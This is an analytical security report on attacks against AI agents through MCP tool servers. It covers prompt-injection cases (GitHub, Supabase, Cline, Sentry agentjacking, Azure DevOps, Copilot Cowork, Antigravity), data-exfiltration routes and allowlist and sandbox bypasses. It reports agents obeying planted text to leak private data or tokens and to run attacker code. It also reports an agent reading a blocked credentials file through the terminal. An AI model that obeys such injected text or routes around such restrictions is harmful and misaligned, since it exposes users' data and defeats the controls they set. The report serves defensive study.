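The study's two detailed examples are flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Both flaws let the server reach files outside the project it was serving, but the maintainers fixed them differently.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-68143, was in a tool for creating repositories, which accepted any folder that the server's process could reach. Creating a repository in a folder made its contents available to the server's other tools, some of which return the text of files. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 because they intended the server only for existing repositories.

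CVE-2026-27735 was a vulnerability in the tool that stages files, or selects them for the next commit. The tool relied on a software library that didn't check whether a file was inside the repository, so a file from elsewhere on the machine could enter the repository's records. Another tool could then display the file, or a later upload could send it out. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27735* explains that version 2026.1.14 instead stages files with Git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository. The vulnerability's public record appeared later, on 25 February 2026.

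Removing the tool that creates repositories is the more secure fix, because an attacker can't influence the arguments of a tool that no longer exists. Users lost little, since most people rarely create repositories and can do so without an agent. The maintainers could hardly remove staging as well, because a Git server needs it to prepare a commit. They kept staging and restored the check that limits it, so users' safety now depends on that check working.

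Path checks are easy to get wrong. Huang and colleagues point to two earlier flaws in MCP's reference server for files. One check compared only the beginning of a path, so it also admitted neighbouring folders with similar names, and the server could also follow links out of the permitted area. Relying on Git's existing check seems safer than writing a new one, because Git has to recognise a repository's boundaries anyway.

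The check also has to use the right boundary. Confining files to their repository would not have fixed the flaw in the creation tool, because turning a sensitive folder into a repository put its files inside the boundary. To catch that attack, the server would have had to check that the folder was within the user's intended workspace before creating the repository.

Neither repair changed the permissions of the server's process, so another mistake in its code could expose the same key files. This server accounts for three of the 24 vulnerabilities in He and colleagues' dataset. A limit on the process can contain mistakes that nobody has found yet. When Huang and colleagues ran their attack on the old staging tool inside a sandbox, the operating system blocked access to the planted credential even though the code still had the flaw. They did not run the same three tests on the creation tool,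 whose flaw they identified from its code. The advisory credits Yarden Porat with the original report of that flaw and one of the study's authors with the patch.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

According to the official announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 included changes to harden authorization. Most of them concern how a host obtains access tokens for remote servers.

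When a remote tool server requires a login, the host sends the user to an authorization server, which checks who they are. After the user agrees, the authorization server returns a short code, which the host exchanges for an access token. Ordinarily, many apps share one authorization server. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that MCP reverses this, because one host deals with many tool servers and potentially many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one authorization server may be able to trick the host into sending it a code that a legitimate one issued.

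Under the new rules, the host must record which login service it is using and compare this with the name in the reply before it exchanges the authorization code. If the names differ, it must stop. The protection is incomplete because login services only "should" include their name. If a service omits its name and has not advertised support for the feature, the host may proceed. The revision also forbids a host from registering credentials with one login service and reusing them at another.

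According to Tigera, the specification has required tokens that work for only one tool server since June 2025. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers, and it must not pass the host's token on to the services behind it. These rules limit where a thief can use a stolen token. The specification also recommends short-lived access tokens, which limit how long the thief can use it.

These changes do almost nothing for local servers. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), already directed them to take credentials from their environment, and the new one repeats the rule word for word. Authorization is optional in both. A local server with a laundering flaw can still read the same files under the new protocol.

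The new checks don't prevent borrowed access either, because they only establish who holds a token and where it is valid. When an agent follows injected text, the host sends a genuine token to the right server, so every check passes. The specification uses the term "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, in which an attacker exploits a user's earlier consent to obtain a token through an intermediary server.

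The token's scopes, the permissions it carries, limit what an attacker can do with borrowed access. The specification advises hosts to request only the scopes they need, but if the server doesn't indicate which ones those are, the host should request every scope the server lists. When a later task needs more, the host should request a new token that combines the old permissions with the new ones, so that the user doesn't have to approve the same things repeatedly. As a result, malicious text that the agent reads in the afternoon could lead it to use a permission the user granted for a task that morning.

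### Does the new protocol turn prompts into stolen credentials?

The most contested change concerns sessions. Previously, a remote server could give the host a session ID, which the host sent back with each request in a header that the model never saw. The server could use the ID to track a shopping basket, for example. The new protocol has no sessions. A server that needs to remember something can return an identifier, called a handle, in a tool's result, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The announcement describes this as an improvement because the model can carry a handle from one tool to another.

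Nik Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, sees a danger in making handles visible to the model. Kale argues in VentureBeat that "a handle planted or read via prompt injection is a valid credential" (*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, 2026).

Under Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a server that requires a login must verify every request and must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. It should also tie each handle to the user who created it and refuse it from anyone else. A stranger who steals a handle then gains nothing without the victim's login, and a planted handle fails because it belongs to another user. GitHub pull request numbers already work this way, since anyone can know the number of a private pull request but only people with access can open it.

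These rules require servers to verify each request but only recommend tying handles to their owners. A developer might check that every caller has logged in but forget to check that the handle belongs to that caller, and then one customer could use another's handle. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, advises servers to check the handle and the login together on every call, but this advice isn't binding either.

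Kale is right about remote servers that have no login. Alexander's proposal acknowledges that a handle on these servers is necessarily a bearer token, and it recommends long random handles that expire. Randomness stops attackers from guessing a handle but doesn't help once the model has repeated it to them. These servers expose a secret of their own by design, because they return the handle in a tool's output. Errico and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,800 unauthenticated MCP servers on the public internet, though not all of them would need handles.

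The problem may not be new. Backslash Security, whose analysis Kale cites, contrasts handles with session IDs, which it describes as bound to the user or the connection. But Alexander reports that MCP's Python kit matched requests to sessions by ID alone, without checking that the login belonged to the same person, so anyone with a login who obtained another user's session ID could take over that session. Akamai, which Kale also cites, credits the revision with eliminating session hijacking at the protocol level, but agrees that developers now have to build more of the safeguards themselves.

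Handles can leak more easily than session IDs because they appear in the conversation, where injected text could make a model repeat them. The model never saw session IDs. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of other agents. Few existing servers probably need to switch to handles. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers classified by a language model, 90% made no reference to session IDs in their own code and only 2.5% used them to store application data. New servers may use handles more often now that the specification recommends them.

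Kale's remedy, validating handles on every request, would stop other people from using a stolen handle on any server that has logins. It would not stop the user's own agent from using the handle on an attacker's instructions, because the handle and the login would both belong to the user and the server could not detect that the instructions came from someone else.

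## How data leaves through outbound access

An attacker who has led an agent to a key or a private file still has to send the data somewhere they can read it. Email is the obvious route, but many published leaks used less obvious ones, such as an image in a chat message or a request made by somebody else's server. There are four known kinds of route, and a control that blocks one often leaves the others open.

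### Tools that send

Mail, chat and web tools are built to send text off the machine, so an attacker who can influence what the agent sends and where can extract data without exploiting a flaw in the tools. To prevent this, the host or the server can limit the agent to a fixed list of recipients, or show the user the whole message and its recipient before it is sent.

Web requests are harder to recognize as a way for data to leave because most people think of them as a way to bring text in. To fetch a page, a program sends the page's address to the site that holds it, and the address can carry extra text after the site's name. Search engines commonly receive queries this way. If an agent puts a secret in the address, the site's owner can read it in the site's logs, whatever the page contains. A tool that only reads web pages can therefore send data to any site it can open.

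In the Claude app, Anthropic's web-fetching tool deals with this by letting the model open addresses that the user typed or a search returned, but not ones the model composed itself. Willison described in July 2026 how Ayush Paul got around this restriction. The tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a long series of links, and the order in which Claude followed them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Claude hadn't composed any of the addresses, but each choice among 26 links revealed a letter. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

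Developers who build on Claude can also limit the tool to a list of permitted sites. Willison considers this much stronger protection, provided that none of those sites can be used to send data out, which he calls "a tricky proposition".

### Writes that outsiders can read

Data can also leave through tools that never contact the attacker, such as those that open pull requests, comment on support tickets or share files. This happens when the agent writes the data somewhere that unintended readers can see it. The clearest example is a pull request in a public repository, which the attacker can read.

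The place where an agent sends stolen data need not be public. In January 2026, Willison reported a finding by the security firm PromptArmor about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. By default, Cowork allowed outgoing web traffic only to certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files through that API to an attacker's account, where the attacker could later retrieve them.

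A filter that checks only the domain can't stop an agent from uploading data to an attacker's account on a service the user also uses, because both accounts are on the same domain. Access has to be limited to the exact repository, folder or account. For example, if the agent's token works only for a single private repository and it has no other token to use, it can't publish anything elsewhere on the service.

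### Content that makes another program fetch

Mail programs, chat apps and the hosts' own chat windows often load images from the web and show previews of links. To do so, the reader's program requests an outside address, and that address can contain data, just as a fetch tool's request can. An agent can therefore send data out just by writing a message that includes such an address.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison covered in May 2026, demonstrates this on Microsoft's agent for Microsoft 365. Copilot Cowork has the user's own access to mail, chats and files. Microsoft's documentation says that the agent asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, the company's chat program. PromptArmor found that it sends messages to the user without asking, and that users can't change this. These messages could contain images from outside addresses.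 When the user opened one, their mail or chat program sent the attacker's site whatever the agent had put in those addresses.

In the demonstration, the agent put download links there. Copilot Cowork can obtain links that let anyone who has them download a file without logging in, so a short address was enough to leak a whole document, and a limit on the amount of outgoing data would hardly have helped. The leak happened in a different program after the agent had finished, so a log of the agent's network traffic would not have recorded it. Copilot Cowork's activity view didn't show the contents of the message either.

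The planted text was five lines in a skill, a file of agent instructions that the user had found online. It worked in all five trials, which puts its true success rate above 55% at 95% confidence. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Copilot Cowork was choosing between. Benchmarks of newer models show far lower rates, but they may not be a fair comparison, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill but has no reason to follow instructions on a web page. PromptArmor says the attack does not depend on where the text comes from, but all the trials it reports used the skill.

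PromptArmor presented the finding as a risk in the product's design rather than a bug, and it records no response from Microsoft. A year earlier, Microsoft had told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed EchoLeak, another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that customers were unaffected. PromptArmor advises administrators to reduce what Copilot Cowork can reach, for example by blocking downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. This severely limits users, who can then view the affected files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

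A more direct control is to stop the reader's program from loading outside images and previews in anything an agent has written. A website can do this with a content security policy, which limits where the browser can load images from. Email is harder because the recipient may open the message in a mail program that the agent's maker doesn't control.

### Servers that make requests for others

Many tool servers fetch web addresses, for example to convert a document or extract text from a page. The request comes from the server's machine, not the caller's. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is the misuse of such a server to reach an address that the caller could not or should not reach.

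Companies often let their internal systems answer requests without a login because they assume outsiders can't reach them. An outsider who can choose which address a server inside the network requests may be able to reach them anyway. In cloud computing, a particularly valuable target is the metadata service, which can give a rented machine temporary credentials and answers only requests from that machine. A fetch tool on the machine can make such a request on an outsider's behalf. The server is then another confused deputy, misusing the authority that comes from its position in the network.

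An attacker who controls an agent can use a tool server that fetches URLs to request an internal address and bring a secret into the model's context. The attacker can also send a secret out by requesting an address on their own site, even if the agent's sandbox allows traffic only to its tool servers. Refusing internal addresses prevents only the first kind of request, while a list of approved destinations restricts both.

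*MCP-38* classes SSRF as an ordinary web vulnerability, which a server's developer should fix by checking input. It puts the chaining of harmless tools in a separate category that requires isolation in the host. This division works well for requests to internal addresses but less well for requests to the attacker's site, because a general web-fetching tool is meant to open outside pages on request, and its developer may have nothing to fix.

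Padilla (2026) looked for SSRF and other flaws on live MCP servers in *Exposed by Design*. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and internet scanning services, and checked which ones answered as MCP servers. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640. The program Corvus then tested 414 of these, in part by calling their tools with inputs designed to reveal a flaw. It flagged 29 servers (7%) for SSRF, 18 for exposing tokens, and 38 for command injection, which lets a caller run commands on the server's machine. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories covering all types of flaw.

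Padilla details one SSRF case, in which a document server had a tool that fetched any address. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked for the cloud metadata address, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla retrieved no credentials but inferred from the delay that the server could reach the metadata service. An unanswered request can also cause a long delay, so the timing is better evidence that the server tried to reach the address than that it succeeded. The fix limited the tool to approved domains.

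Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses. He sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them used other protection, such as a fixed token or an API key. It's unclear how many were open to anyone. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers had tools that required no credential, yet the paper's ethics section states that none of the tested servers required authentication.

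The attacker in this study is a stranger who calls the server directly over the internet. Padilla excludes servers that run on the user's own machine, and also prompt injection through an agent, so the 7% does not measure how many servers a hijacked agent could use to send data out. That share might well be larger, because a fetch tool can send data out even if it has no flaw. The same is true of tools that run commands, since a command can usually make a web request. Padilla counted 687 command-running tools across the 640 servers, apparently from their names and descriptions.

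The 7% may also be too high for internet-facing servers in general. Corvus could not test servers that rejected its first requests, so less protected servers are probably overrepresented in the tested group. Many servers were also short-lived. Of the 464 confirmed in the third scan, 193 were gone three days later.

### What "no internet access" leaves out

Administrators who want to isolate an agent typically block all network access from its sandbox except to the few services its work requires. Any of those services may pass data on. Claude Cowork's allowlist failed this way even though it allowed traffic only to services that Anthropic had approved.

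Google's code editor Antigravity had a similar problem. Its agent can use a browser, limited to sites on an allowlist. According to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, which Willison covered in November 2025, the default list included a public service that records web requests for anyone who sets up an address. In PromptArmor's demonstration, text hidden in an online programming guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's project and use the browser to send them in a web request to that service, where the attacker could read them.

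A second restriction failed in the same demonstration, although both were switched on in the settings. The default settings blocked the agent's file reader from opening the credentials file, so the agent read the file through the terminal instead.

Google responded with a warning about data exfiltration that users see when they first open the editor. PromptArmor did not formally report the finding because Google had indicated that it already knew of the risk. Johann Rehberger noted on the blog Embrace The Red that Google had also publicly listed such leaks as known issues and said it was working on fixes.

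Rehberger's Embrace The Red post, *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, describes two more ways for data to leave the same editor. The agent could read web pages with a tool that ran without the user's approval, and the editor loaded images in the agent's replies. Removing the request-logging service from the browser's allowlist would not have blocked either route. Rehberger had reported both problems in May 2025 to Windsurf, the older editor on which Antigravity was based.

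Other allowlists have failed for different reasons. Willison describes a leak from the email program Superhuman, which could load images only from approved domains. One of these was a Google domain that hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a request's URL. An injection in one email could therefore send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's form. Salesforce's allowlist included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and showed that they could receive customers' contact data there. Both companies fixed the problem, and Salesforce also began blocking its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

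An administrator therefore has to know who runs each approved domain and whether strangers can store data or open accounts there. What the domain lets strangers do can change after it goes on the list. The large general-purpose services that agents most often need are also the most likely to allow both.

Data can also leave a sandbox through the services that support it. Copilot Cowork runs its code in a sandbox intended to block network access, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that a helper service outside the sandbox would make requests on that code's behalf. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem.

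A claim that an agent has "no internet access" usually covers only one process. To verify it for the whole agent, someone would have to trace the agent's output through every connected tool, the services behind those tools and the programs in which people read the results. They would have to check again after each new tool or mail program. This is much easier for an agent with one narrow job than for an office assistant like Copilot Cowork, whose output can end up almost anywhere in a company.

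### Where the 33% figure comes from

Anyone researching how common unrestricted outbound access is will probably find the claim that a third of MCP tools allow it. The claim comes from Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (July 2025), a post that also promotes Docker's tools for running MCP servers in isolation. The post says that 33% of analyzed servers allow "unrestricted URL fetches", but later gives the same percentage for tools. These claims differ because one server can have dozens of tools. Docker credits the figure to academic research without naming the paper or its authors. heise online's *MCP security nightmare* notes that the post relies on studies by security companies.

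The original study therefore remains unidentified. The closest earlier match comes from a security-testing company and appeared four months before Docker's post, in Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025):

| Flaw | Equixly | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 43% | 43% |
| Unrestricted fetching of web addresses | 30% | 33% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 22% | 22% |
| Other | 5% | not given |

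Two of the three shared figures are identical, so the 33% may be an altered copy of Equixly's 30%, perhaps by way of the paper Docker had in mind. Neither post proves this.

Equixly's number is hard to interpret. The company tested "some of the most popular" MCP servers over about a month, but it doesn't say how many or which ones. It describes its four percentages as shares of the tested servers, yet they add up to exactly 100. That would be a strange coincidence, since a server can have several flaws or none, but it would be expected if the percentages were shares of all the flaws found. In that case, 30% of the flaws involved unrestricted fetching, and the share of servers affected is unknown.

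Both posts concern servers that will fetch any address they receive. Neither measured whether data had leaked, or what share of servers can connect to the internet at all. That share must be close to 100% for local servers without a sandbox, because an ordinary program can usually connect to any address.

Other counts are far lower because they measure different things. Only 1.6% of the tools in Zhao and colleagues' census were confirmed network tools. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories contain an exploitable vulnerability of any kind. A web-fetching tool that opens any address might count toward Docker's 33% but not toward Trend Micro's estimate, because users installed it to open addresses.

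## Documented cases, stage by stage

Five public cases from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how a leak unfolds in a product that people use, which surveys of server weaknesses can't show. One of the cases involved a real attacker.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that a planted bug report could make an agent publish information from private GitHub repositories. That July, Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* reported a similar finding by the company General Analysis about Supabase, a database service.

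The other three cases date from 2026. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, described how a bug report could expose the publishing keys of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Eight days later, someone used one of those keys to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. In June, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) introduced "agentjacking", in which a false report sent to the error-tracking service Sentry leads a coding agent to run an attacker's program. The last case is the hidden text on Azure DevOps that Underhill covered. Manifold Security had published that finding on 21 July, according to Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026).

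| Case | Text planted in | What carried it in | Access used | Result | Attack or demonstration | Vendor's main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Public bug report | GitHub's tool server | User's GitHub account | Private details in a public pull request | Demonstration | Secret scanning; optional filter on authors |
| Supabase | Customer's support ticket | Supabase's tool server | Database key exempt from row-level rules | Stored tokens copied into the ticket | Demonstration | Warnings to the model; optional read-only mode |
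| Cline | Title of a bug report | Cline's automated triage | Cline's publishing token | Unauthorised release | Real attack, entry route unconfirmed | Triage agent and long-lived npm token removed |
| Agentjacking | False error report | Sentry's tool server | Developer's account on their own machine | Test program ran | Demonstration | Filter for one text string |
| Azure DevOps | Hidden comment in a pull request | Microsoft's tool server | Developer's own permissions | Data leaked from other projects | Demonstration | Unclear; an existing safeguard missed this route |

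### Text from outsiders, tools from the vendor

Most of the attacks began in a place where outsiders normally leave text. Any GitHub user can file a bug report on a public project, and any customer can write a support ticket. Outsiders can also send error reports to Sentry, because websites that use it contain a public key, called a DSN, for that purpose. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that the key only allows writing and that Sentry documents it as safe to publish. That was reasonable while people read the reports, but once coding agents began reading them, strangers could use the key to put text in front of a program that can run commands. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in a similar way, after somebody added a permission.

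On Azure DevOps, the injected text was in a pull request description, where a reviewer couldn't see it in the browser but an agent still read it. Companies mostly keep Azure DevOps projects private, so the most likely attacker may be someone who already has access to one project, such as a contractor, and wants data from another.

In four of the cases, the planted text reached the model through the service's own official tool server, which nobody had tampered with. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* stresses that the GitHub demonstration did not exploit a bug in the server.

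In Cline's case, an automated job inserted the title of each new bug report directly into the agent's prompt. The agent had a built-in tool for running commands, and the case involved no tool server.

### Borrowed access and stolen secrets

The GitHub demonstration, which used repositories Invariant Labs had set up for the test, is a clear example of borrowed access. A user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open bug reports on a public project. The agent read the planted report, fetched information from the user's private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public project. This revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary.

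The attacker in this scenario never sees the user's access token. The Azure DevOps case is similar because the agent used the developer's legitimate permissions to access other projects.

The Supabase case combines both kinds of harm. Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, describes each party's access in the demonstration. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's agent in the code editor Cursor connected with a key called service_role, which bypasses the database's row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user can see. The agent therefore had far more access than the support staff.

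When the developer asked for the latest tickets, the agent could follow instructions that a customer had planted in one of them, use the service_role key to read a table of access tokens for other services, and copy the tokens into the ticket, where the customer could see them. The company would then have to replace those tokens. Replacing the service_role key would achieve little, because it never leaked.

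Agentjacking could lead to theft more directly, because the model doesn't need to read or repeat any secrets. An attacker's program running on a developer's machine has the developer's privileges, and Tenet Security says it can reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and Git credentials, among other things. In the proof of concept, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the agent downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled. A malicious package could have run in the same way, so the test is evidence that an attacker could have taken the secrets, but not that Tenet took any.

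### A stolen token and an unauthorised release

Cline's maintainers added the triage agent on 21 December 2025 to give new bug reports a first response. They limited its GitHub permissions so that it could read the code and write on bug reports, but could not change the code or publish a release.

The triage job nevertheless shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache stores files so later jobs don't have to fetch them again. An attacker who ran code in the triage job could leave altered files there, and the nightly job would load them while it held the publishing tokens. This connection would not have appeared in the agent's list of permissions.

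The tokens for nightly releases gave the same access as those for ordinary releases. Two of the three stores that distributed Cline tied tokens to the publisher rather than to a particular product. On the third, the JavaScript package registry npm, Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. When Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt.

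Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, including by messaging its chief executive. He published on 9 February after receiving no substantive reply. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), within 30 minutes of publication the company removed the triage agent and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to check the work showed no active tokens, and on 11 February Cline told Khan that it had revoked them all.

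On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program that installed a second AI tool, OpenClaw, on users' machines without their consent. Cline published a clean replacement about eight hours later. The title of Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives the number of affected machines, but Grith sells security products, and Cline's own account doesn't give a number.

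The theft and the release are certain, but the role of prompt injection is only probable. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says this is unconfirmed. Cline explains how an attacker could have taken that route but does not establish that this attacker did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the injection. Grith, however, states as fact that the attacker found Khan's proof of concept on a test repository and used it.

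The dates support injection as the most likely explanation, because the tampering happened while the vulnerable agent was running. They also suggest that the thief had the tokens before Khan went public. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on to the company.

In its first reply to Khan, Cline argued that the exposure was reduced because maintainers had to approve production releases. This argument is weak because the approval was a step in Cline's own release process, and someone with a stolen token can publish to a store without going through that process. Cline's claim that it delivered no malicious code is better supported. Its comparison with the previous version showed that the program itself was identical and only the installation script had changed. But the attacker could have used the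 same token to publish something much worse.

Cline's repairs mostly removed capabilities. It deleted the triage agent and stopped using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials. It also eliminated long-lived npm tokens, so npm releases now come only from its automated jobs on GitHub. There is no longer a standing npm token to steal or forget to revoke, although an attacker who took over the release job could presumably still publish from it. If Cline automates triage again, the new agent will have read-only access and no tool for running commands. Cline says that giving a model such a tool while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

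Cline was able to remove the agent because its maintainers could go back to reading bug reports themselves. The other vendors were selling or maintaining a connection that customers wanted to keep.

### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet's most quoted figure is 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those whose public Sentry keys would accept a false report. The figure doesn't measure how many of them let a coding agent read those reports.

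A second figure, more than 100, is for agents that acted on the injected errors. Tenet describes this as "controlled testing" but also reports that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Muncaster calls these organisations real-world targets, while Pinggy, which makes networking tools, says they had consented. The result would be good evidence about current practice if the agents were running in their owners' ordinary settings, but agents set up for a test might be unusually permissive.

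The 85% success rate comes from agents that were connected to Sentry and working on its reports. Many of the 2,388 exposed organisations may have no such agent, so multiplying the two figures would not give a valid estimate of the number of victims.

Even so, 85% is high for June 2026, when the best models resisted most injections in benchmarks. The user's request probably explains much of the gap. Someone who asks an agent to fix a Sentry error wants it to act on the report, so the planted text looks like part of the task, as did the skill file that misled Copilot Cowork. Tenet also formatted its text to look like Sentry's repair advice.

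Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack, as The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also reports. Pinggy attributes most of the attack's failures to agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If Pinggy is right, approval prompts protected developers where that instruction would not have.

Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". It argues persuasively that it cannot reliably pick out malicious error messages as they arrive, because genuine ones often contain code. Withdrawing the public keys would not help much either, because websites need them to report errors.

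But the argument applies only to the point where Sentry receives reports. Sentry also makes the tool server that passes them to agents, and that server could clearly separate a sender's text from Sentry's own advice. The false report would then no longer look like Sentry's advice, though a model might still follow it.

Sentry did add a filter that blocks the particular string in Tenet's demonstration, but an attacker can use a different one. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Tenet had reached coding agents through Sentry again, this time via Seer, Sentry's own AI agent.

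Because there is so little protection at the source, whoever runs the coding agent has to provide the rest. Tenet, which sells security for agents, published protective settings for Claude Code and Cursor. Forkast notes that these settings reduce the damage from an injection but don't prevent it.

### GitHub and the limits of filtering

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing its server, because the weakness lay in the design of the whole agent. It recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also promoted its own product, which can limit an agent to one repository per session.

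flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* dismisses the finding as a matter of configuration. GitHub had offered access tokens limited to chosen repositories for years, so users could simply leave the private ones out. For the demonstrated attack, this is correct. With a token that covers only the public project, the agent cannot read the user's private repositories whatever the model decides to do.

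The objection is weaker for a developer who wants help with a public project and a private one. A token that covers both makes a leak between them possible again, even if it excludes all other repositories. The developer could use a separate token for each or follow Invariant's rule of one repository per session, but then the agent couldn't do work that involves both, such as moving a fix from the private code to the public version.

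Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant found that many users allow calls permanently. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation requests protect people only if they check the details of every action, which becomes tiring when an agent takes dozens of them.

GitHub's first relevant fix, announced in August 2025, was to have its hosted tool server scan calls involving public repositories and block those that contained a recognisable secret, such as an access token (GitHub, 2025). Most users can override the block. The scan would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because a salary is not the kind of secret it detects. GitHub warned that the feature would miss leaks of data other than such secrets.

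In December, GitHub (2025) added several controls on what the agent reads. One, on by default, removes text that people can't see, such as invisible characters and hidden parts of a web page. This helps against the kind of trick Manifold used on Azure DevOps, but it doesn't remove visible instructions.

Lockdown mode, which users have to switch on, is much stricter. In public repositories, it hides from the model any bug reports, comments and pull requests written by people who lack permission to change the code. The planted report in Invariant's demonstration would not have reached the model, so GitHub could do more on its side than Invariant had suggested. This is a serious drawback for an open-source project, whose public bug tracker exists largely to collect reports from strangers. DevClass raised this objection months earlier, when a similar filter was only a proposal.

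The filter can also fail. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of GitHub's tool server. When several people shared one running copy, the server used the first person's login for everyone's trust checks. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that an incorrect check could let an outsider's text through to the model. The flaw was rated medium severity, but it could affect the very users who had chosen the strictest setting.

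Microsoft had a similar problem on Azure DevOps. According to *Invisible Ink*, Microsoft had already built a safeguard but left one route uncovered. Covering that route would again limit what reaches the model, but the developer's agent would still have access to other projects.

The same GitHub release that introduced lockdown mode also let users switch on individual tools instead of whole groups. GitHub presented this mainly as a way to reduce context use, which it said could fall by 60% to 90%. Choosing individual tools may also be the best protection for an agent that only needs to read, because an agent with no tool for writing to GitHub can't publish private data there.

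### Supabase's warnings and its read-only mode

Supabase rejected one part of the criticism, saying in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which remains fully enforced. This is true in a narrow sense, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules exempt the service_role key. But rules that exempt the agent give no protection against it, and Supabase concedes in the same passage that the server had higher privileges in this case. The dispute is about whether to call the problem a bypass, and the customer in the demonstration could see the tokens either way.

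Supabase also said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. That is somewhat reassuring, but such leaks are hard to notice because the database receives ordinary queries from a developer's usual connection.

Supabase had tried to make the model more resistant by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had checked that the attack no longer worked on weaker models. It also experimented with using language models to detect dangerous text. These measures, which all rely on a model to detect the attack, lowered the risk but did not eliminate it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

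Supabase's main advice was to keep agents away from live customer data and connect them to test databases or anonymised copies. This removes the private data from the combination, so even a successful injection exposes little of value. Supabase admits that many of its users build alone and work directly on their live databases, so the people most at risk are probably the least likely to have a test copy.

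Read-only mode removes a different capability by running queries as a database user without write permission, so the agent cannot copy the tokens into a ticket. The database enforces this limit, so it holds even if the model follows the planted instructions. Willison described this as removing one leg of the lethal trifecta and noted that the documentation already recommended the setting when General Analysis published its finding.

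Supabase recommends read-only mode but still doesn't require it. Its current instructions tell users to add the setting to the server's address, and without it the server can write. Even in read-only mode, the agent can read every table that its role can reach. If the same agent has an email or web tool from another maker, it can send the tokens out that way, and Supabase can't prevent this by changing its own server.

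## What trusting a tool's intent can and cannot prevent

None of those five cases involved a malicious tool. Checking who made the GitHub or Supabase server would have turned up a reputable company and left the user just as exposed. Much of the usual advice still relies on trusting the server's publisher, a scan of its description and code, the user who approves its calls, or the model that chooses them, and each kind of trust stops some attacks.

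### Vetting the publisher

Vetting means finding out who makes a server, whether they still maintain it and whether the copy on offer is theirs. It is the main protection against a malicious server. Approval prompts and a well-trained model can't replace it, because malicious code in a local server can read keys and send them away without the model calling a tool.

A malicious server can also do damage through legitimate ones. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) added fewer than 25 lines to the example weather server from MCP's official documentation. These gave the server a tool that sends data to a free web service, and instructions that described checking the user's bank balance as part of personalising the forecast. They connected this server to Claude Desktop alongside a legitimate one for Monzo, a British bank, which had access to an author's account. When the user asked for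 a forecast, the agent fetched the balance through the bank's server and sent it out, with the user's location, through the weather server. The setup took less than two hours and cost nothing.

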